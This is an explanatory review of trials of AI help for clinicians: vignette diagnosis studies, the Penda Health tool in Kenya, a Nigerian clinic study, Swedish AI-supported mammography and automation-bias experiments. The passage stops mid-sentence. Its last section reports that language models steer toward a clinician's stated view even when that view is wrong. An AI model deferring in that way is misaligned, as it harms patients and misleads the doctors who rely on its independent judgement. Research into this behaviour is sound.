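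Searching and a second look thus more than doubled accuracy without any AI, which suggests that the nephrology trial's 20-point gain would have been smaller if the control group had had a search engine. But RaDaR's gain was beyond what doctors achieved with the internet, so AI can help a great deal even when the control group is well equipped. Chen and colleagues excluded eight doctors who did not finish, which weakens the comparison slightly. They also found the worrying side effect that doctors with RaDaR reported high confidence 66% of the time when they were wrong, compared with 27% in the control group.

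The results probably also depend on whether doctors see the AI's answer automatically or have to ask for it. In the first trial, doctors could use the chatbot as they liked, and it answered what they asked. Everett and colleagues had doctors submit the whole case, and Bentegeac and colleagues showed them a finished suggestion. No trial randomised this difference, so the comparison is only suggestive. Doctors in the Everett trial also had more practice with AI; 39% used it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the first trial.

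Another trial shows that doctors may make little use of a strong model when they can choose whether to use it. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test of medical advice from questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. One question concerned a woman with advanced skin cancer who wanted to continue her drug despite a severe reaction to an infusion of it. In April 2026, the researchers gave cases like this to 101 general doctors, who wrote 606 treatment plans. Each doctor did two cases with the usual resources, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The scores counted harmful recommendations and omissions, and gave more weight to severe errors.

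Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. Many doctors hardly used GPT-5.4. Those who used AI sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and left many of its good recommendations out of their plans, so they scored lower than the best models alone. The gains were larger when the researchers compared doctors who actually used AI with those who didn't, but that comparison wasn't randomized, because the doctors chose whether to use it.

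The effect of training remains unknown. Both groups in Qazi and colleagues' trial in Pakistan had the 20 hours of training, so the trial measured the effect of access to AI among trained doctors. Qazi and colleagues nevertheless present their result as evidence that doctors need education in AI, and Bentegeac and colleagues cite it similarly. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to give AI to both trained and untrained doctors. Long training is evidently not essential, since the doctors in Everett and colleagues' study had only a brief demonstration.

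### What a written case leaves out

By the time a doctor reads a vignette, someone else has done much of the diagnostic work. Goh and colleagues made a case harder by replacing the term "livedo reticularis", which would have pointed to the diagnosis, with a description of a purple, red, lacy rash. But somebody had still examined the patient's skin, noticed the rash and judged it worth mentioning. In a clinic, the doctor has to do this herself, and also decide what to ask, which tests to order and which of the patient's remarks to ignore. Real records are scattered and full of irrelevant detail. A real patient may also have several illnesses at once, whereas each nephrology vignette led to a single diagnosis.

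The AI's scores when working alone depend on this preparation even more than the doctors' scores do. GPT-5 scored 77% using facts that clinicians had selected and put in order. Goh and colleagues and Bentegeac and colleagues both warn that such a score is not evidence that the model could diagnose patients without a doctor. The NOHARM cases are closer to practice because they began as real questions with some context missing, but the researchers still added details where a case was unclear.

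Difficult cases are also far more common in vignettes than in a normal working day. Goh and colleagues left out simple cases with few plausible diagnoses. Suppose that 90 of every 100 patients at a clinic have complaints that its doctors diagnose correctly without AI. If AI raises accuracy by 20 percentage points on the other ten, it adds two correct diagnoses per hundred patients. Those two may matter a great deal, but a trial would need thousands of patients to detect the difference.

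Diagnostic accuracy on simulated cases is a surrogate outcome. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if the right treatment follows, the patient can get it, and the illness would not have cleared up by itself. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a Kenyan trial with 9,691 real patients, AI assistance did not significantly reduce the number of patients whose treatment failed.

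## Do patients fare better when clinicians have AI help?

Two large trials have followed real patients whose clinicians had AI help. In Kenya, a language model that checked clinicians' notes improved the notes and treatment plans but did not clearly benefit patients. In Sweden, an AI system that sorted mammograms helped radiologists find more breast cancers while doing much less reading, but its effect on the cancers that screening misses is still uncertain.

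### An AI that checks every visit

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and treats patients without a doctor present. In 2024, Penda gave its officers AI Consult, a tool built on a language model. The tool gave advice only when officers requested it, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

In the version that followed in January 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o automatically checks the notes so far each time the officer completes part of the electronic record, such as the patient's history or the diagnosis. The officer then sees a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that she can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that she has to acknowledge before she continues, though she can still keep her original decision.

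Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without it. A panel of 108 doctors read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had AI. The doctors found that, in the main study period, officers with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

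These gains came only after Penda persuaded its officers to use the tool. During the first month, officers with AI left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as in the control group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. Treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) explains that many officers did not yet realise how important the red alerts were. Penda then coached them and told each one how they compared with colleagues. The rate of unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among officers with AI and stayed near 40% in the control group.

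The doctors on the panel judged only what the officers had written down. AI Consult looks for gaps in the record, so an officer who adds a missing detail gets a better rating even if the patient receives the same treatment. The doctors also often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. Their agreement was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

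Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the control group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in about 57% of the control group's visits, yet about 96% of that group's patients who answered felt better. Most of the errors therefore did no harm that a patient would notice within a week.

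### Counting treatment failures

The next trial began four days after the first study ended, and its main measure was how patients fared. Ambrose Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Research assistants who did not know which officers had AI phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit.

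A case counted as a treatment failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two Kenyan family doctors reviewed each reported case, again without knowing whether the officer had AI help.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, and reported the result as an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with AI divided by the odds without it. The odds are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't. When failure is this rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two percentages.

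| | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Better rating for the diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Better rating for the treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Better rating for the completeness of the notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Correct use of antibiotics for fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |

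A ratio below 1 favours AI in the first two rows, and a ratio above 1 favours it in the others. The ratings come from a panel of Kenyan family doctors who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. AI clearly improved all three ratings, but the trial did not establish that it reduced treatment failures. The researchers also did not find better prescribing of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or more diagnoses of high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons included few patients. Officers with AI prescribed slightly cheaper antibiotics, which saved about 15 cents per patient, while running the AI cost 4 cents.

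### How can the raw and adjusted results disagree?

The raw figures show slightly more failures with AI, while the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 suggests about 23% fewer. Both can be correct if AI was more common in clinics where treatment fails more often. The example below uses invented figures for two clinics.

| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4%) | 33 of 1,100 (3%) |
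| Clinic with healthier patients | 11 of 1,100 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics together | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

AI reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic. But most of the AI group attends the clinic with sicker patients, so the group does worse overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing patients mainly with others at the same clinic.

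Patients in the real trial were just as unevenly spread. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, while Pipeline had 90 with AI and 585 without. Such differences can easily arise by chance when researchers randomise officers and a clinic has only six or seven of them, so the adjusted result is the better guide. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

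The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which would have been a very large improvement for a tool that checks notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

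The comparison may also understate the effect of AI Consult. During the first study, officers with the tool gradually triggered fewer red alerts, as if they had learned to avoid common mistakes. If some of them were in the trial's control group, they may have kept those habits. Penda's care was also already unusually good for the region. Earlier automatic reminders and other efforts to improve quality had raised officers' adherence to treatment guidelines from 40% to over 90%.

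### Good advice that officers followed only in part

The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The family doctors judged the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so they must also have faulted many responses that followed the advice at least in part.

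If the experts were right, patients missed much of the AI's potential benefit because officers didn't act on its alerts. But an officer may have had a good reason for not acting that she didn't write down. For example, an alert might recommend a blood test that the patient has already refused because he can't afford it. Someone who reads the record later would see sound advice and no response. The trial can't show how often this happened, because nobody else examined the patients.

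### Four ways to judge the same care

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports on 660 visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in early 2025. A community health worker first saw the patient and wrote a care plan, then could revise it after a language model commented on it. Next, a doctor at the clinic examined the same patient from scratch and provided the treatment, so the AI did not affect anyone's care. The doctor later assessed both versions of the plan without being told which one came after the AI's comments.

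The researchers also offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms. Academic doctors from a teaching hospital reviewed the written records of 59 patients, chosen because the clinic's doctor had found serious problems in the first plan or a large difference between the two plans.

| Who or what judged the plans | Basis for the judgement | Result with AI |
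|---|---|---|
| Health workers | Their own visit and the AI's comments | Said AI helped them give better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic doctors | Written records of 59 patients | Share of plans with an error 16 percentage points lower |
| Clinic doctors | Their own examination of the patients | Share of plans with an error about 1 point lower |
| Laboratory tests | Blood and urine samples | Fewer negative malaria tests, more negative tests for the other two conditions, no clear gain in cases found |

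The clinic doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans, so there was plenty of room for improvement. After reading the AI's comments, the health workers made many changes, including to the prescriptions for 54% of patients. Yet the share of plans with an error hardly fell, with an interval from 4 percentage points lower to 2 points higher. The clinic doctors did find some small improvements. For example, the share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points.

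The academic doctors reviewed unusual cases, but the two groups of doctors can be compared on the same 59 patients. The academic doctors saw an improvement of 16 points in these cases, while the clinic doctors saw only about 4, which could easily be due to chance. With so few patients, chance may also explain part of the difference between the groups.

Much of the disagreement seems to concern high blood pressure. The AI often prompted health workers to deal with it, and the academic doctors gave more credit for this than the clinic doctors did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better. The clinic doctors, who had met the patients, may have doubted that treating high blood pressure would solve the problem the patients came with, or that the patients would keep taking the drugs. High blood pressure was also a low priority under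 the clinics' own guidelines unless there were signs of severe heart disease.

The laboratory results do not depend on anyone's opinion. After the AI's comments, health workers asked for 27 more anaemia tests, of which only one was positive. The researchers' own testing found anaemia in about 11% of eligible adults, so the AI was not directing tests to the right people. But the clinic doctors were no better at choosing whom to test. They had ordered tests for four of 49 patients with anaemia, the same number as the health workers without AI. A doctor who has examined the patient has more information than one who has only read the notes, but can still be wrong.

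The researchers also compared each of the AI's suggestions with the clinic doctor's plan. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers acted on a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. The suggestions may have been less useful because the health workers had recorded too little about the patient. When the researchers gave the model the doctor's description of the patient instead, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the doctor's plan.

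Both Penda studies in Kenya relied on doctors who read records, as the academic doctors in Nigeria did, and Penda's software let officers copy parts of the AI's suggestions into their notes. The higher ratings at Penda may therefore reflect better care, better descriptions of the same care, or both. But the two tools and their users differed, so the Nigerian results don't prove that Penda's ratings were misleading.

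### An AI that divides the work of reading mammograms

Breast screening is a narrower task, since a radiologist mainly decides whether to call a woman back for more tests. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. A Swedish trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms were worth a second reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI system, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of all mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists had instructions to recall women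 in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious spots. Radiologists were told to look at the whole image before turning the marks on. The same 16 radiologists read images from both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read, so a difference in their skill can't explain the results.

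| | Double reading without AI | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 93 | 82 |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers (interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The lighter workload also helps because many countries are short of breast radiologists. But the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the extra detection came from the marks, the risk scores or the instruction to recall women at the highest risk. It also did not test the AI without a radiologist.

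The last row of the table, the rate of interval cancers, is closer to what matters for patients. These cancers appear after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, or within two years, and are often more aggressive than those found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This is a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

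The trial mainly tested whether AI increased interval cancers by more than 20%, and showed that it did not. It did not show that AI reduced them, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the 12% difference as an established reduction. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but the numbers are small.

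Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those without it, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared among their patients in the following two years. Some of the other 65 may have been slow-growing cancers that would have caused trouble later, so finding them early could still help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The two groups may also have differed by chance in how many women had cancer.

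Hernström and colleagues found some evidence against widespread overtreatment. Most of the additional cancers detected were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the mildest form of early, non-invasive cancer. But, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial was not designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Similarly, colonoscopy aids help doctors find more precancerous growths but have not been shown to prevent deaths.

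Better software may not quickly fix the problem of interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammography AI on past screenings. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers.

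### Why better decisions may not reach the patient

Even when AI improves a surrogate outcome such as the treatment plan, patients may benefit little. Suppose that treatment fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic, and that clinicians' mistakes cause 10 of these failures. An AI detects six of the mistakes, and clinicians act on three of the alerts. One of those three patients can't afford the new treatment. The AI therefore prevents two failures, and the failure rate falls from 2.0% to 1.8%. A trial would need nearly 150,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and more if it randomised clinicians instead of patients.

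These figures are invented, but the Kenyan trial shows similar losses at several points. Most of the patients had infections or fevers, and many such illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does. Officers often followed good advice only in part. Even a correct diagnosis often didn't lead to further care, and an alert can't pay for a test or persuade a patient to come back. Only about a fifth of the patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment, and about one in twenty of those the officers considered at risk of diabetes had a test.

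Detection is more likely to lead to treatment in mammography, because a suspicious image leads to a recall and a biopsy, and Sweden can treat the cancers it finds. But there were only 175 interval cancers among about 106,000 women, too few to show whether AI had reduced their number.

Researchers can also miss real benefits if they measure patient outcomes too soon. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes over many years, so it would hardly affect treatment failures within 14 days. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she said, she would have sent him home. His cold would probably have cleared up within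 two weeks, and the visit might have been recorded as a success in a follow-up call.

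## What do experts do when the AI is wrong?

The management consultants who chose the wrong brand with GPT-4's help probably relied on it too much, but nobody recorded what they thought before they read its analysis. Medical researchers have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, more directly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error it causes. A doctor makes a commission error when she acts on wrong advice, for instance by diagnosing cancer in healthy tissue that the AI marked, and an omission error when she overlooks a tumour because the AI did not mark it.

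Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors in the AI's advice. Everyone in the experiment gets AI advice, but the researchers make some of it wrong for a randomly chosen half. If that half does worse, the wrong advice is the reason. This method gives even a small experiment plenty of errors to study, but planted errors may be more common than real ones, or easier or harder to spot.

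Researchers can also record each answer before and after the advice, as the nephrology trial did. If a doctor correctly diagnoses eczema but changes her answer to psoriasis after the AI suggests it, the two answers show that she abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing wrong advice. The same records show how often good advice corrects a mistake. This method can work with errors the AI makes on its own.

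### Trained doctors and planted errors

Qazi and colleagues ran a second Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In mid-2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal resources and could also read GPT-4o's recommendation for each case. The recommendations were unaltered for half the doctors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious mistakes into three of the six. About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

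| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted fall (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If all the harm came from the other three, the score on those fell by about 28 points and the accuracy of the top diagnosis by about 37 points. Doctors who never opened the recommendations can't have been misled by them, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

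The doctors' training did not fully protect them from wrong advice. It may have helped, but we can't tell because the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

### Earlier experiments with medical images

Experiments had found strong automation bias before doctors began to use chatbots. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

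| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done alone. Some of the gap between the columns may reflect help from right suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the radiologists used a pretend product with a high error rate.

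In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did measure unaided performance. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. Each clinician judged two cases alone, three with an ordinary AI model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

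Unaided clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points (interval 0.5 to 5.2), and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5). At those rates, the harm would cancel out the benefit if clinicians used a biased model in about one case in five.

Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. This could have exposed the bias. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a map that highlights an old patient's thin bones, which have no bearing on pneumonia. But even with the heatmap, accuracy with the biased models fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over no heatmap could easily be due to chance.

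### Answers corrected and answers spoiled

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) recorded doctors' answers before and after AI advice. The 46 participants came from 21 countries and all worked in dermatology, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

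The AI, called CORA, retrieved passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook, chose an answer and cited the passages it used. It used Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital could run on its own computers. Doctors first answered a question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its citations, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones, so the net gain was

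(110 − 23) ÷ 736 = 11.8 percentage points.

To measure how well doctors told good advice from bad, which the average doesn't show, Chanda and colleagues looked only at cases where following CORA would change whether the doctor's answer was right. The adoption rate is how often doctors switched to CORA's answer when they were wrong at first and CORA was right. The resistance rate is how often doctors kept their answer when they were right at first and CORA was wrong. A doctor who always recognised the better answer would score 100% on both.

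Doctors adopted CORA's right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%, interval 56.9% to 71.4%). When CORA contradicted a doctor's right answer with a wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%, interval 51.0% to 78.4%) and gave it up in the other 17. Doctors who deferred to the AI would have resisted almost none of its wrong answers, so these doctors were using some judgement.

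The two rates also show where the overall gain comes from:

gain = (share of cases where only the AI is right × adoption rate) − (share where only the human is right × (1 − resistance rate)).

CORA alone was right in 23.2% of decisions and the doctor alone in 6.5%, so the formula gives 14.9 − 2.3 = 12.6 points. The actual gain was slightly smaller because doctors also abandoned six right answers that matched CORA's. The doctors' equal rates produced far more corrections than losses because CORA was right much more often than the doctors when they disagreed.

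### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Developers often add citations so users can check an AI's answer. In this study, doctors' behaviour depended strongly on whether they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate, when CORA was right | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
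| Resistance rate, when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

It made sense for doctors to consider the citations. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought that a passage supported CORA's answer, that answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But when the answer was wrong and a passage seemed to support it, doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

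No passage could have supported a wrong answer, but a passage could be about the right disease or drug without answering the question. Suppose the question is how to treat rosacea, a skin condition, in a pregnant woman. A passage recommending an antibiotic for rosacea looks relevant, and a busy doctor might not notice that the recommendation applies only to patients who aren't pregnant.

The resistance rates come from 23 and 25 cases. Their intervals are wide, 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%, but they don't overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A bigger problem is that nobody randomised the apparent support. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it convincing may have read the passages more generously. Some confusing questions may also have misled doctors about both the passage and the answer.

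Citations themselves may increase trust. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts trusted a language model's answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. Researchers could test this in doctors by showing one group a wrong answer with a relevant-looking passage and another group the same answer without any citation.

The study also had no group that reconsidered the questions without CORA, so a second look may explain part of the improvement. It included only questions for which CORA had classified the retrieved material as sufficient, which left out more than half of the original collection.

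### Why does the measured harm vary so much?

In a lung pathology trial, wrong advice did almost no harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each read 658 cases with and without an AI, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. In the 5,264 readings with AI, the pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses that they got wrong without it. They did worse with AI in 32 readings (0.6%), and they had adopted a wrong answer from the AI in only 12 of these (0.2% of all readings with AI).

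| | Advice that was wrong | Source of the errors | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | Planted | Score 14 points lower than with unaltered advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms | Planted | Accuracy 37 to 60 points lower than with right suggestions |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases from biased models | Planted | Accuracy 11 points lower than unaided |
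| Chanda and colleagues | 92 of 736 decisions (12.5%) | The AI's own | 17 right answers lost (2.3% of decisions) |
| Guo and colleagues | 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%) | The AI's own | 12 right answers lost (0.2% of readings) |

The lung AI did less harm mainly because it gave wrong advice far less often. The pathologists were not especially good at rejecting its mistakes. When it was wrong, their final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of 120 readings and was right in only 26. The AI's advice led them to give up 12 right answers, and they kept at most 26, so their resistance rate was at most 26 of 38, or 68%, about the same as the dermatologists' 65%. This rate is a rough estimate because the 120 readings come from only 15 cases, each read by eight people.

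An AI's own errors also tend to fall on cases that people find hard. Without AI, the pathologists were wrong in about 17% of readings overall, but in at least 81 of the 120 readings (about two thirds) where the AI was wrong. The dermatologists were initially wrong in 29% of all decisions, but in 48% of those where CORA was wrong. The AI can't spoil an answer that was already wrong. Planted errors can fall on easy cases too, where there are more right answers to spoil, so experiments that use them may exaggerate the harm from an AI's natural errors. However, these experiments are closer to what would happen if a system failed in an unexpected way, for example because of a hidden bias against old patients.

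The studies also use different denominators. Guo and colleagues divide the lost answers by all readings, most of which came with good advice, while Dratsch and colleagues report accuracy only on mammograms with wrong suggestions. A hospital needs a figure like Guo's to know how many patients an AI will harm, and one like Dratsch's to know whether its doctors would catch a serious failure.

Experts' responses to wrong advice also depend on how convincing it looks, which can depend on its format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases. Some worked alone, and others had advice from GPT-4, including the model's own errors. When GPT-4 gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation, radiologists' answers matched its wrong diagnoses in 25% to 31% of cases.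 When it explained its diagnosis step by step, the figure was 30%. But when it listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood, their answers matched a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases.

A list shows alternatives, but radiologists may have taken the range of options as a sign of careful work and then chosen the first. The comparison between formats is imperfect because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each, and some radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone. The step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2), which suggests that explanations can help, unlike the heatmaps in the earlier experiment. A radiologist can check a written argument against the facts of the case, but with a heatmap she has to guess why the highlighted area matters.

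People check an AI's output less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction required extra work. Rosbach and colleagues tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. In about 7% of the assessments, the experts replaced their own correct estimate with the AI's wrong one. A time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

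Experience often helps experts resist wrong AI suggestions, but not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI marked harmless features of blood vessels in the brain as possible aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without AI. In the mammography experiment, however, even very experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions.

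### Ignoring good advice

A doctor who rejected every suggestion would have a resistance rate of 100% but gain nothing from the AI. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants in a dermatology task for professionals came close to this. They resisted wrong advice 85% of the time but adopted right advice only 10% of the time. Misleading advice still lowered their accuracy from 51% to 44%. The kidney specialists and other doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions were less extreme, but they too kept a wrong diagnosis in more than half of the cases where GPT-5 had the right one.

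Research reviewed in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) suggests that experts are more prone to rejecting correct advice, while novices more often follow bad advice. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore a correct AI, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis. Experts' confidence can protect them from wrong suggestions but also lead them to dismiss correct ones.

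When the answer is a number, researchers can measure partial reliance with the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate).

The weight an expert gives to the AI's advice is measured by how far she moves from her first estimate towards the AI's. If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI estimates 60%, and she settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its figure. Rosbach and colleagues report that people in earlier experiments typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice. Their own pathologists gave the AI's estimate almost as much influence as their own. They relied on it more under time pressure, and the more experienced ones relied on it less. Splitting the difference is sensible when both estimates are about equally good,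 but it guarantees some error whenever one of them is exactly right.

People also seem to have little sense of whether an AI's influence on them was good. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The rankings of 65 students improved and those of 26 got worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had helped. Experts may be better judges of this than second-year students.

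Experience with real patients might not correct the mistake either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI wrongly classified some simulated patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Regardless of their opinion of AI, most of the doctors gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them.

### When the doctor misleads the AI

Errors can also start with the doctor rather than the AI. In the earlier trial of a customised GPT-4, the AI agreed with doctors more when it had already seen their answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm this does when the doctor is wrong. The researchers gave 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight language models, all older than the leading models of late 2026. Each model listed possible diagnoses from the case alone, then again after reading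 a clinician's view. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis.

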